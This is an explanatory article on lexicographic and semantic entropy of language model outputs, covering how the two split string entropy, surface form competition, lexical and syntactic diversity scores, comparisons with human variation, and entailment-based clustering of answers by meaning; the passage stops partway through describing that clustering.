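# Lexicographic and Semantic Entropy of Language Model Outputs and How They Are Measured

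## Wording, meaning and the entropy of each

Lexicographic entropy and semantic entropy measure how much a language model's answers vary when it is given the same prompt many times. A language model is a program that continues text partly at random, so for most prompts it can produce many different continuations, some likely and some rare. Two continuations may differ only in phrasing, like "The capital of France is Paris" and "France's capital is Paris", or they may make different claims, like "Paris" and "Rome" as answers to the same question. Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies, while lexicographic entropy measures how much the wording varies among answers with the same meaning.

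Someone who asks a medical question five times and gets five different answers has good reason to distrust all of them, but five phrasings of the same answer are little cause for worry in themselves. A measure based only on the exact text can give the same number in both cases. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) criticise the standard entropy calculation for mixing the model's uncertainty about what to answer with its uncertainty about which words to use.

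### Tokens, strings and sampling

A language model works in tokens. A token is a piece of a word, often three or four characters long, although very common sequences and important words such as numbers usually have a token to themselves. Given a prompt x and the tokens it has produced so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. A string s is a finite sequence of tokens s₁, s₂, …, s_N, the last of which is a special token that marks the end. The probability of the whole string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken in the light of those before it:

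p(s | x) = p(s₁ | x) × p(s₂ | s₁, x) × … × p(s_N | s₁, …, s_(N−1), x)

If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the whole string has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. Each further token multiplies this by at most one, so a long string nearly always has a tiny probability, even if each token was easy to predict.

To sample from the model is to draw the first token at random according to these probabilities, append it to the text, draw the next one, and carry on until the end token comes up. A different random seed gives a different draw and perhaps a different answer. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how adventurous the draw is. If the model gives token i the probability p(i), sampling at temperature T uses

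p_T(i) = p(i)^(1/T) / Σ_j p(j)^(1/T)

A temperature of T = 1 leaves the token probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the most likely token, and higher ones make the probabilities more even. For example, if two possible tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, these become 0.94 and 0.06 at T = 0.5, and 0.67 and 0.33 at T = 2.

Entropy therefore always depends on the sampling settings as well as the model. Farquhar and colleagues sampled their answers at temperature 1. At each step they kept only the 50 most likely tokens, and among those only the most likely ones that together made up 90% of the probability. They drew one more answer at temperature 0.1 to serve as the model's best attempt. The same model's answers to the same question would vary far less at that lower temperature.

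### Surprisal, entropy and perplexity

The surprisal of an outcome with probability p is −ln p. With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. An outcome with probability 1 has surprisal 0, one with probability 0.5 has 0.69 nats, and one with probability 0.1 has 2.30 nats. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the surprisal of a string is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens. For the three-token answer above, the sum is 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11 = 1.02 nats.

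Entropy is average surprisal, with each outcome weighted by its own probability. Write S for the string that the model happens to produce. The string entropy for a prompt x is

H(S | x) = − Σ_s p(s | x) ln p(s | x)

where the sum runs over every string the model could produce. It is zero if one string has all the probability. If N strings are equally likely and nothing else is possible, it is ln N. That gives a handy way to read any entropy H: e^H is the number of equally likely options that would be just as hard to guess among. Nobody can carry out the sum over all strings, so in practice researchers estimate it from samples. In the literature the same quantity goes by other names. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, the paper that introduced semantic entropy for language models, call it predictive entropy, and Farquhar and colleagues call their version of it naive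 entropy.

Perplexity describes a single string. It is the exponential of the average surprisal per token:

PPL(s | x) = exp( (1/N) × Σ_i −ln p(s_i | s₁, …, s_(i−1), x) )

The three-token answer has an average surprisal of 0.34 nats per token, so its perplexity is about 1.4. On average, predicting each token was about as hard as choosing among 1.4 equally likely tokens. Low perplexity means that the model assigned high probability, on average, to the tokens in the text.

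Answers can vary widely even when every one of them has low perplexity, because small choices at each step add up over the length of a text. Suppose a model writes answers of exactly 20 tokens and chooses each token from two equally likely options. Every answer has a perplexity of 2, which is very low, but there are 2²⁰ possible answers, a little over a million, and the string entropy is 13.9 nats.

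A second confusion comes from the source of the text. Lexicographic and semantic entropy both concern the model's own outputs. The average surprisal of those outputs is the model's string entropy, but the average surprisal of text written by people is a cross-entropy, which measures how well the model predicts human writing. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) uses this cross-entropy, computed as the logarithm of a model's perplexity on existing texts, to estimate how unpredictable English is per token. The estimate is too high when the model's probabilities differ from the true ones.

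### Three ways for two answers to be the same

Separating wording from meaning requires defining when two strings count as the same. Kuhn and colleagues distinguish three kinds of equivalence: lexical, where the strings use exactly the same symbols; syntactic, where they have the same grammatical form; and semantic, where they mean the same thing. The table gives an example pair for each kind, plus a pair that differs by only one synonym.

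| First sentence | Second sentence | Same symbols | Same grammar | Same meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France. | (an exact repeat of the first) | yes | yes | yes |
| Paris is the capital of France. | Berlin is the capital of France. | no | yes | no |
| Paris is the capital of France. | France's capital is Paris. | no | no | yes |
| The news made her happy. | The news made her joyful. | no | yes | yes |

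Lexical equivalence implies the other two, and no other implications hold among the three. The sentences in the Berlin pair have the same grammar but state different facts, while those in the pair with "France's capital" state the same fact in different constructions.

The meaning of a string depends on its context. "He is at the bank" can mean that he is seeing a cashier in one conversation and that he is fishing in another. Context can also make very different strings equivalent. "Paris" isn't a statement on its own, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it means the same as "The capital of France is Paris." Kuhn and colleagues therefore compare answers together with the question, and treat two answers as equivalent if each follows from the other.

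A meaning class is a set of strings that all have the same meaning as answers to a given prompt. For these classes not to overlap, sameness of meaning must be an equivalence relation: every string means the same as itself; if A means the same as B, then B means the same as A; and if A means the same as B and B means the same as C, then A means the same as C. *A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) notes that these conditions are necessary and sufficient for dividing a set of texts into separate clusters. The definitions assume that the last condition holds, although it is the most likely to fail because small differences in meaning can add up along a chain of near-paraphrases.

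The probability of a meaning class c is the total probability of the strings in it, and semantic entropy is the entropy of those totals:

p(c | x) = Σ_(s in c) p(s | x)

H(C | x) = − Σ_c p(c | x) ln p(c | x)

### How the two entropies add up

String entropy splits exactly into a part for meaning and a part for wording. To see why, think of the model's answer as the outcome of two draws: first a meaning, then a way of putting it. (The model need not work like this inside. The probabilities come out the same either way.) Since each string belongs to exactly one meaning class, the probability of a string s in class c factors as

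p(s | x) = p(c | x) × p(s | c, x)

where p(s | c, x) is the share of the class's probability that falls on this particular wording. Taking −ln of both sides turns the product into a sum: the surprisal of the string is the surprisal of its meaning plus the surprisal of its wording given that meaning. Averaging over all strings gives

H(S | x) = H(C | x) + H(S | C, x)

The last term is the lexicographic entropy. Written out, it is an average over the classes, each weighted by its probability:

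H(S | C, x) = Σ_c p(c | x) × H(S | c, x)

where H(S | c, x) is the entropy of the wordings inside class c. *Meaning to Form* (2019) describes a conditional entropy of this sort as the average additional number of bits that it takes to specify something for someone who knows another variable already. Here the someone knows what the answer means and lacks only the exact text.

Textbooks derive the same result from the chain rule for entropy, which in general has one more term, H(C | S, x), the uncertainty about the meaning that remains once the string is known. That term is zero here because the string determines the meaning. If an answer were ambiguous even in its context, so that one string could belong to two classes, the term would be positive and the simple sum would fail. The sum also fails if one replaces the string probabilities with length-normalised ones, as many implementations do.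 Length normalisation replaces a string's log-probability with its average per token, so that long answers don't look uncertain merely because they are long. Kuhn and colleagues point out that this practice has little theoretical justification, and the resulting values can add up to more than one across strings.

"Lexicographic" is not a settled term for the remainder. It has nothing to do with dictionary order, and most papers avoid the word. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024), for instance, uses the phrase "lexical and syntactic uncertainty" for uncertainty about how to phrase the answer. Elsewhere, "lexicographic entropy" could equally mean the whole string entropy, so the formula is worth checking. Similar names can also refer to different calculations. *Quantifying the Reconstructability of Astrophysical Methods with Large Language Models* (2026) computes a "lexical entropy" from keywords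 and a semantic entropy from embeddings, which represent a text's content as numbers. These are two separate measures of the same outputs, and they need not sum to a total.

Kuhn and colleagues illustrate semantic entropy with the question "What is the capital of France?" and a model that has three possible answers.

| Answer | Probability of the string | Meaning | Probability of the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
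| Paris | 0.5 | Paris | 0.9 |
| It's Paris | 0.4 | Paris | 0.9 |
| London | 0.1 | London | 0.1 |

The string entropy takes all three answers as distinct:

−0.5 ln 0.5 − 0.4 ln 0.4 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.347 + 0.367 + 0.230 = 0.943 nats

The semantic entropy first merges "Paris" with "It's Paris":

−0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.095 + 0.230 = 0.325 nats

For the lexicographic entropy, look inside each class. Within the Paris class, "Paris" has 0.5/0.9 = 0.556 of the probability and "It's Paris" has 0.444, which gives an entropy of 0.687 nats. The London class has one wording and so an entropy of zero. Weighting by the probabilities of the classes:

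0.9 × 0.687 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.618 nats

The sum is 0.325 + 0.618 = 0.943. Rounded to two places, the figures are 0.33, 0.62 and 0.94, which seem to be off by 0.01 only because of the rounding. About two thirds of the apparent uncertainty is about whether to put "It's" before the name.

Exponentiating an entropy gives the equivalent number of equally likely options, which turns the sum into a product. The total entropy of 0.943 nats is equivalent to e^0.943 = 2.57 equally likely strings, which is 1.38 meanings times 1.86 wordings per meaning.

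If "It's Paris" is changed to "Rome" and the probabilities stay the same, the string entropy is still 0.94 nats, because it depends only on the probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Each answer is now in its own class, so the semantic entropy is also 0.94 nats and the lexicographic entropy is zero. The two cases can't be distinguished from the string probabilities alone.

Real answers show the same pattern. Farquhar and colleagues print three sampled answers to each of four questions, all from LLaMA 2 Chat 70B, an open model from Meta. Three samples are far too few for a serious estimate, and they used ten for their own measurements. But as an exercise, one can calculate the entropy as if the three printed answers were the only ones the model could produce, each with a probability of one third.

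| Question | The three answers | String entropy | Semantic entropy | Lexicographic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What sector of construction do refineries, mills and manufacturing plants belong to? | The industrial sector, in three phrasings | 1.10 | 0 | 1.10 |
| What is the function of the stard10 protein? | Three unrelated functions | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0 |
| Which European country has fado as its national music? | Portugal, in the same sentence each time, once without quotation marks around "Fado" | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |
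| When did BSkyB launch its digital service? | "in 1998" once, "on 1 October 1998" twice | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0 |

The refinery and protein questions have the same string entropy. On refineries the model kept giving one answer, and on the protein it gave a new one each time. The fado row is a reminder of how literal string entropy is, since all of its 0.64 nats come from a pair of quotation marks. (Farquhar and colleagues' own naive entropy, which uses token probabilities and length normalisation, was low for that question.)

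In the BSkyB row, the clustering method put the bare year and the full date in separate classes, so the model was scored as uncertain, although the answers are compatible and most people who ask the question would accept either. Merging them would have given a semantic entropy of 0 and a lexicographic entropy of 0.64. The total entropy depends on the model and its sampling settings, while the split between wording and meaning also depends on which answers are counted as having the same meaning. Distinguishing meanings more finely either moves entropy from the wording column to the meaning column or leaves the split unchanged. A semantic entropy is therefore hard to interpret without an account of what counted as the same meaning.

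Communication theorists have developed the same construction. Claude Shannon deliberately left meaning out of information theory and studied how accurately a channel can carry symbols. Niu and Zhang (2024), in *A Mathematical Theory of Semantic Communication*, seek a theory for cases where the receiver needs only the meaning. They define a "synonymous mapping" that links each meaning to the set of expressions for it, with no overlap between sets. Their example is "happy" and "joyful", the synonyms in the earlier table. To calculate semantic entropy, they sum the probabilities within each set and take the entropy of those sums, just as for language models. The result can never exceed the ordinary entropy of the source. In one of their examples, a source has four expressions with probabilities 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, which gives an entropy of 1.971 bits. Pairing them into two meanings with probabilities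 0.6 and 0.4 reduces the entropy to 0.971 bits. The difference is exactly one bit because each meaning has two equally likely expressions, and a sender who may use any synonym can save that bit.

### When wordings compete for probability

Spreading probability among different wordings of an answer can inflate entropy and also change which answer ranks first. The probabilities of all strings add up to one, so the wordings of a meaning must share its probability. Suppose the right answer to a question is a computer, and a model gives "computer" 0.3, "PC" 0.3 and "telephone" 0.4. The most probable string is "telephone", even though the model puts 0.6 of its probability on the right meaning.

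Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named the effect in *Surface Form Competition* and studied it in multiple-choice tests. A common way to test a language model on such questions is to compute the probability of each option as a continuation of the question and take the most probable option as the answer. One question is what a human should use to submerge himself in water, with the options "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". The model spreads its probability over every possible string, not just the listed options, and a good deal of it goes to "Bathtub", which is correct but not listed. "Whirlpool bath" gets little because it is a rare phrase. Similarly, GPT-3 ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranks "Canada" above "U.S. of A.".

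Their remedy is to divide out how common a phrase is to begin with. They score an option y by

p(y | question) / p(y | a neutral lead-in)

where the lead-in is a short string typical of the task, such as "the answer is:". An option scores well if the question makes it much more likely than it was, however rare it is in general. "Whirlpool bath" and "Bathtub" can then both do well, since they no longer draw on one budget. With the largest GPT-3 model this raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, from 33.2% to 58.0%, and on the everyday-knowledge questions of CommonsenseQA from 61.0% to 66.7%. On the easier part of another science test, ARC, accuracy fell from 73.5% to 63.3%.

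Those gains suggest, but don't establish, that competition between wordings caused the errors. The correction rescales each listed option without adding up the probabilities of its synonyms, and rescaling could help for other reasons. In *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) set out to measure the competition directly. They define it as the total probability of the listed options and all their synonyms, minus the probability of the listed options alone. Nobody can enumerate every synonym, but the total probability outside the listed options is an upper bound on the competition.

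The ceiling implies that, on a single question, competition between wordings cannot have changed the model's pick if the probability left over after the top two options is smaller than the gap between them. For example, if "whirlpool bath" has probability 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, 0.10 is left for everything else. Even if all of that went to synonyms of "puddle", the puddle class would reach only 0.45, and "whirlpool bath" would still be the top choice.

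Wiegreffe and colleagues then tried to reduce the probability left over for answers outside the permitted ones by listing the options in the prompt and adding one or two worked examples. They tested six models, all now several generations old, on three multiple-choice tests. With lettered options and one example, every model put nearly all of its probability on the permitted answers. For models further trained to follow instructions, two examples were enough to rule out any effect of competition in at least 95% of cases.

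Accuracy did not always rise with the probability a model placed on the answer options. On MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, the rank correlation between the two was 1.00 for FLAN-T5 and 0.98 for text-davinci-003, both instruction-trained models. It was −0.84 for curie and OPT 30B, which are plain next-token predictors. Both were most accurate when they placed the least probability on the options, perhaps because a bare question looks most like the text they had learned to continue. The correction of Holtzman and colleagues improved accuracy whenever the prompt did not show the options, but generally lowered it for the strongest models when the prompt did.

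One of their breakdowns comes close to separating wording from meaning. On average, showing models the answer options of MMLU questions without the questions raised the probability on the options from 0% to 67%, but raised accuracy by only about 6 percentage points. Showing the question added about 3 points to the probability on the options and about 12 to accuracy. The list of options mostly indicated which strings were acceptable, and the question was needed to shift probability towards the right one.

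## Measuring variation in words and sentence structure

String entropy and lexicographic entropy both measure variation among many answers to the same prompt. Many published "diversity" scores instead measure either variety within a single text, such as how often a story repeats its own words, or how alike outputs are across many different prompts, with one output per prompt. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (Guo, Shang and Clavel, 2024) calls variation among answers to one prompt "per-input diversity" and variation over many prompts "across-input diversity". A model can score high on one and low on the other. At a temperature near zero, for example, it gives almost the same answer every time to a given question, but its answers to a thousand different questions may use a rich vocabulary. Researchers use the same formulas for all of these, so readers need to know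 which texts a diversity score was computed from to interpret it.

### Estimating string entropy

Entropy is average surprisal, so a sample of answers is enough to estimate it. Draw M answers from the model, take the log-probability that the model gave to each, and average:

Ĥ(S | x) = − (1/M) × Σ_m ln p(s_m | x)

This is a Monte Carlo estimate, which replaces an impossible sum over all strings with an average over random samples. Sampling applies the weights in the entropy formula automatically, because likely strings come up more often. Giulianelli, Baan and colleagues (2023), in *What Comes Next?*, note that the estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions approaches the true entropy.

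A model that answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1 has a string entropy of 0.94 nats. Averaging the negative log probabilities of sampled answers gives an estimate of this entropy. With ten samples, the estimate is exact if the three answers appear 5, 4 and 1 times respectively, but it is 0.78 for counts of 6, 4 and 0, and 1.10 for counts of 4, 4 and 2.

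The plug-in estimate requires no access to the model's probabilities. It puts the observed frequency of each string into the entropy formula. With ten samples it cannot exceed ln 10 = 2.30 nats, the value when all ten strings differ. This limit has little effect for one-word answers but a large effect for long ones. A model that writes 20 tokens, each chosen from two equally likely options, has a string entropy of 13.9 nats. Ten samples from it will almost certainly all differ, so the plug-in estimate will be 2.30 nats, the same as for any model whose answers are long enough never to repeat. The Monte Carlo estimate is 13.9 nats from a single sample, because every string this model can produce has that surprisal.

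For real models, this estimate is correct on average but noisy, because low-probability strings dominate the average, as Kuhn and colleagues warn. Suppose a model gives one answer with probability 0.99 and spreads the remaining 0.01 evenly over a million others. Its string entropy is 0.19 nats. In nine runs out of ten, a sample of ten contains only the common answer, and the estimate is too low at 0.01. If one rare string turns up, its surprisal of 18.4 nats raises the estimate to 1.85, well above the true value.

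The probabilities must also come from the distribution that produced the samples. Many samplers drop unlikely tokens at each step. A sampler that drops "London" from the example above produces "Paris" 5 times in 9 and "It's Paris" 4 times in 9, with an entropy of 0.69 nats. Averaging the model's original surprisals over those samples gives about 0.79, which matches neither the sampler's entropy nor the model's. Anyone who has the full list of token probabilities at every step can rescale those of the remaining tokens to sum to one and use the rescaled values instead. Giulianelli and colleagues regard the distributions behind such samplers as hard or impossible to characterise, which seems too pessimistic when the full list is available.

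Many services return text without any probabilities, however, so researchers have developed a range of measures that need only the texts.

### Comparing the words

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. The simplest measure of variety in wording, distinct-n (Guo and colleagues call it Unique-n), is the share of n-grams that are different from one another:

distinct-n = number of different n-grams / total number of n-grams

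*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024), which compares the common scores and provides software for them, adds up this ratio for n = 1 to 4, so the maximum is 4. The main problem is that the ratio falls as texts get longer, because longer texts reuse words and phrases like "the" and "of the" more often. In a sample of news stories, whole articles averaged 452 words and scored 2.64, while their first three sentences averaged 76 words and scored 3.04, even though the same journalists wrote both.

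One remedy is to compare equal amounts of text. Guo and colleagues draw 40,000 n-grams at random from each set of outputs. *SPA* (2026), a paper on teaching models new facts from rewritten documents, compares 105 rewritings of each source article and cuts each rewriting to 100 words. Cutting texts this way misses repetition near the end of long ones.

Other measures compare the answers two at a time. Rouge-L looks for the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, though other words may come between them. In its usual form it is

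Rouge-L(a, b) = 2 × (words in the longest common sequence) / (words in a + words in b)

Kuhn and colleagues average this over all pairs of sampled answers and call the result lexical similarity:

lexical similarity = 2 / (M(M − 1)) × Σ_(i<j) Rouge-L(s_i, s_j)

Rouge-L can rate two contradictory sentences as more similar than two paraphrases. "The capital of France is Paris" and "France's capital is Paris" share the words "capital is Paris" in the same order, so their Rouge-L is 2 × 3 / 10 = 0.6. "The capital of France is Paris" and "The capital of France is Rome" share their first five words, so their Rouge-L is 0.83. All measures of word overlap have this weakness. They also treat a synonym and an unrelated word as equally different from the original.

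Self-BLEU applies BLEU, a score for machine translation that counts matching n-grams, to the answers themselves. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) gives the formula:

Self-BLEU = (1/M) × Σ_i BLEU(s_i, all the other answers)

A low value means the answers are varied. Pairwise scores take little computation for ten answers but a lot for large collections, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of texts. For about 50,000 training instructions, *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* estimates that pairwise scores would take between 48 and 800 hours of computing.

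Compression is much faster. A program such as gzip shrinks a file by replacing repeated strings with short references to earlier copies, so repetitive text shrinks more. One joins all the answers into one file and calculates

compression ratio = original size / compressed size

By this definition, a high ratio means repetitive text. The direction often causes confusion. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* inverts the ratio in its prose, although its formula is the one above, and *SPA* treats lower values as more redundant. Any repeated string also raises the ratio, whether it is a telling phrase or a standard opening.

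Many of these scores carry much the same information. In six models' summaries of news articles, compression ratio correlated moderately to highly with most of the n-gram scores and only weakly with Self-BLEU. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* therefore recommends a short list: compression ratio, Self-BLEU and a count of how often four-word sequences from one output recur in the others, always reported with the length of the texts.

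### Comparing sentence structure

To measure structure apart from vocabulary, researchers replace each word with its part of speech. A program called a tagger does this, turning "Fares rose quickly" into "noun, verb, adverb." Researchers can then apply any of the measures above to the tags. The best-known example is the compression ratio of tag sequences, called CR-POS. Among the scores in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, it showed the most differences between human and model summaries.

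Giulianelli and colleagues use one distance for both levels:

distance(a, b) = n-grams in a and b without a match in the other text / all n-grams in a and b

For wording they count single words, and for structure they count pairs of neighbouring tags. Suppose that a model answers a question about train fares three times, in one of these two ways:

| Three answers | Tag sequences | Mean distance in words | Mean distance in tag pairs |
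|---|---|---|---|
| Fares rose quickly. Prices climbed rapidly. Charges increased swiftly. | noun, verb, adverb each time | 1 | 0 |
| Fares rose quickly. Fares quickly rose. Quickly, fares rose. | noun, verb, adverb; noun, adverb, verb; adverb, noun, verb | 0 | 0.83 |

The answers in the top row have identical structure but no words in common. Those in the bottom row use the same three words in three orders. "Fares rose quickly" and "Quickly, fares rose" both contain a noun followed by a verb, so two of their four tag pairs match and the distance is 0.5. The other two comparisons have no matching pairs and a distance of 1, so the average is 0.83.

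If the three answers are the only possible ones and equally likely, the lexicographic entropy is ln 3 = 1.10 nats in both rows. Entropy depends on the number of wordings and their probabilities, while these distances depend on how much the wordings differ. Neither distance depends on meaning. "Fares fell quickly" contradicts "Fares rose quickly", but the distance between them is only 0.33 in words and zero in tag pairs.

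Longer runs of tags can expose habits that word counts miss. Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, define a syntactic template as a sequence of tags that recurs at least a set number of times in a body of text. "A romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" have only the word "a" in common, but both run determiner, adjective, noun, preposition, determiner, adjective, noun. To find templates, Shaib and colleagues tagged each collection of texts and kept the 100 most frequent tag sequences of a given length, from four to eight tags. They then calculated

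template rate = texts with at least one template / all texts

templates per word = average number of templates in a text / average number of words in a text

The researchers asked a range of models, from the 7-billion-parameter OLMo to GPT-4o, to summarise sets of film reviews. On average, 95% of the model summaries contained a six-tag template, compared with 38% of the human texts. Part of that gap comes from the choice of measure. The 38% is an average of the human summaries (46%) and the source reviews (29%), and a longer text is more likely to contain at least one template. Per word, the human summaries had 0.040 templates and both OLMo and GPT-4o had 0.041, while Llama-3-70B had 0.151, nearly four times the human figure. Genre also matters. In medical evidence reviews, which follow a fixed form, 83% of human texts and 88% of model texts contained a template.

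The template rate in OLMo's film summaries stayed between 95.8% and 97.8%, whether OLMo always took the most likely token or sampled more freely. The templates seem to come from the model's pretraining data. Shaib and colleagues found 75% of OLMo's templates among the most common tag sequences in a sample of that data, but only 34% of randomly chosen sequences that were not templates. The method needs a collection of texts, so it is better suited to comparing models than to measuring variation among ten answers to one question. Tagging errors also carry over into the counts.

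A sequence of tags doesn't show which words belong together, so researchers use a parser to draw a tree linking each word to the word it depends on. One way to compare two trees is the tree edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and relabellings that turns one into the other. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) lists tree edit distance and entropy over syntactic trees among the existing measures. In its simplest form, this entropy is calculated from the observed frequency of each distinct tree and has the same maximum as entropy over distinct strings.

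Guo and colleagues consider the edit distance too slow for large collections and use a method called the Weisfeiler-Lehman graph kernel instead. Each word in the tree starts with its part of speech as a label. The method then repeatedly extends each label with the labels of the neighbouring words, so that after a few rounds a label describes a small piece of the tree. Two sentences are close if they contain similar numbers of the same pieces. Syntactic diversity is the average distance over all pairs of sentences:

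syntactic diversity = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ_(i<j) d(tree_i, tree_j)

This measure ignores word order. In all three orderings of "Fares rose quickly", both "fares" and "quickly" depend on "rose", so the trees are identical and the distance is zero, compared with 0.83 for tag pairs. Rewriting "The storm destroyed the bridge" as "It was the storm that destroyed the bridge" changes both the tree and the tag pairs.

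Guo and colleagues applied their measures to six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and five writing tasks, with one output for each of 10,000 prompts per task. Diversity in words had a correlation of 0.13 with diversity in structure and −0.14 with diversity in meaning, while structure and meaning correlated at 0.55. On story writing, models trained to follow instructions used more varied words but less varied structures than their untuned versions, a difference that a single diversity score would hide. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), an experiment on people writing stories with AI help, treats diversity as something no single score captures, and its plan specified a set of measures in advance.

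The models' stories used sentence structures similar to those in human stories, but left out many that people used. For every model, more than 99% of its sentence trees were close to some tree in the human stories. The share of human trees that were close to some tree in a model's stories was lower, ranging from 35% for Llama-3.1 to 75% for Qwen2.5 and Falcon.

### Model samples against human answers

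Guo and colleagues had one text per prompt, so their results don't show how much answers to the same prompt should vary. To study this, Giulianelli and colleagues collected several human responses to each input. They measured distances within each set of responses in words, tag pairs, and meaning, using sentence embeddings for meaning. They could not use entropy because nobody knows the probabilities with which people produce sentences.

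They chose four tasks for which data with at least five human responses per input already existed: translation from English to German, simplification of sentences, story writing from a prompt, and the next line of a conversation. For each input they took up to ten human responses (five for conversation) and ten samples from a model. They then subtracted the average distance among the human responses from the average distance among the samples. A negative result means that the model varied less than people did. With ordinary sampling from the model's own probabilities, the average gaps on a scale from 0 to 1 were:

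| Task and model | Words | Tag pairs | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, Opus-MT | −0.249 | −0.152 | −0.129 |
| Simplification, Flan-T5 | −0.042 | −0.048 | −0.017 |
| Story writing, GPT-2 | −0.001 | +0.069 | +0.004 |
| Conversation, DialoGPT | +0.060 | +0.041 | +0.065 |

For scale, splitting the human responses into two groups and comparing them in the same way gave average gaps of at most 0.023, though conversation had too few responses for this check. The translation model stood out for varying less than people did. Ten people translated "reacted cautiously" in six different ways, while all ten of the model's samples contained the phrase "vorsichtig reagiert". In conversation, the model varied more than people did. After a speaker mentioned having to take a business call, the human replies were all some form of "sure, go ahead", while the model produced long and sometimes incoherent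 statements such as "You don't need a business call. You need a friend."

Giulianelli and colleagues conclude that the models vary too little on constrained tasks and too much on open-ended ones, but on average the story model exceeded human variation only in sentence structure. The story comparison needs the most caution because human stories averaged 660 words, while the models stopped at 100 tokens. The human baseline also depends on how researchers collected it. They told the people who simplified sentences to use different kinds of rewriting, and some of the people who continued conversations wrote several replies each and could deliberately make them differ. All four models are no longer current, so the study's lasting contribution is its method, which compares a model with people on the same input and measures wording, structure and meaning separately.

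### Agreement with human judgment

*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2021) introduced the standard test of diversity scores. For one part of the test, people wrote sets of responses with either similar or different content. *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference* (2022) explains that the writers had to vary their language in both cases, so even the sets with similar content vary widely in wording. A good measure of wording should therefore be poor at distinguishing the two kinds of set. Another part labels each set with the sampling temperature used to generate it. Tevet and Berant found that such settings mostly change the form of the text rather than its meaning.

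*I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) tested a measure similar to entropy, which is how improbable a language model rates each response given the earlier ones. The measure was between 3.7% and 21.0% less accurate than a comparison of sentence embeddings at telling varied sets of responses from uniform ones. Some of the uniform sets were paraphrases of one dramatic story ending. The model rated those endings as improbable in themselves, which made the sets look more varied than they were.

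Two papers from November 2026 suggest that measures of word overlap track judged diversity less closely than measures of meaning do. In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026), three people sorted ten batches of creative work into clusters of similar ideas. The share of distinct two-word sequences had a rank correlation of 0.39 with the number of clusters, while two measures of meaning each reached 0.92. With only ten batches, 0.39 could easily be chance. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) used a language model as the judge, so its evidence on human opinion is indirect. N-gram scores came close to their maximum for sets that the judge rated only 2 or 3 out of 5, whereas embedding distances kept rising across the whole scale. Once answers share few phrases, word overlap can't measure any further difference between them.

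*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2025), which studied short sentences about everyday situations, found that word-based scores consistently overestimate diversity and are high even for randomly generated sentences. The scores were more reliable when the sentences were well written. The ratings used to judge the scores also came from a language model, partly because people tend to confuse a set's variety with its quality.

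Human ratings are an imperfect standard for measuring diversity because the quality of the writing may influence them. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), three people rated sets of five stories from each of three training methods. One method's stories averaged only 1.8 out of 5 for quality, and its human diversity rating was lower, relative to the other methods, than its automatic score. The paper suggests that readers may be reluctant to call a set of bad stories diverse.

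*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) tested measures of variety within single texts, using 100 stories by people and 100 by models. People rated each story for creativity and ten related qualities, and these ratings were compared with seven automatic scores, including perplexity, distinct n-grams and three scores from syntactic templates. Most correlations lay between −0.2 and 0.2. The strongest positive correlation, 0.29, was between CR-POS and how elaborate the story seemed, so raters tended to find stories with more repetitive grammar slightly more elaborate. These results count against using such scores to measure creativity, but they provide little evidence about how well the scores measure variation among answers to the same prompt, because each score was calculated from a single story.

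## Deciding which answers mean the same

To calculate semantic entropy, researchers sort a sample of answers into clusters by meaning. They can't do this by counting shared words, because an answer can have more words in common with a contradiction than with a paraphrase. They therefore use a second model, called the judge, to compare two answers at a time and determine whether they mean the same thing.

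### Bidirectional entailment clustering

One text entails another if the second has to be true whenever the first is. "Ana owns a red car" entails "Ana owns a car", but not the other way round, since the car might be blue. If each of two texts entails the other, they are true in exactly the same circumstances. Kuhn and colleagues turned this two-way test, bidirectional entailment, into a clustering method:

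1. Join the question to each answer, so that "Paris" becomes "What is the capital of France? Paris".
2. Put the first answer in a cluster of its own.
3. Take the next answer and compare it with the first member of an existing cluster, testing entailment in both directions.
4. If both tests come out as entailment, add the answer to that cluster. If not, try the next cluster.
5. If no cluster matches, open a new one. Repeat from step 3 until every answer has a cluster.

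They used DeBERTa-large as the judge, a fairly small language model trained on sentence pairs labeled for entailment. It classifies each pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral (neither of the two).

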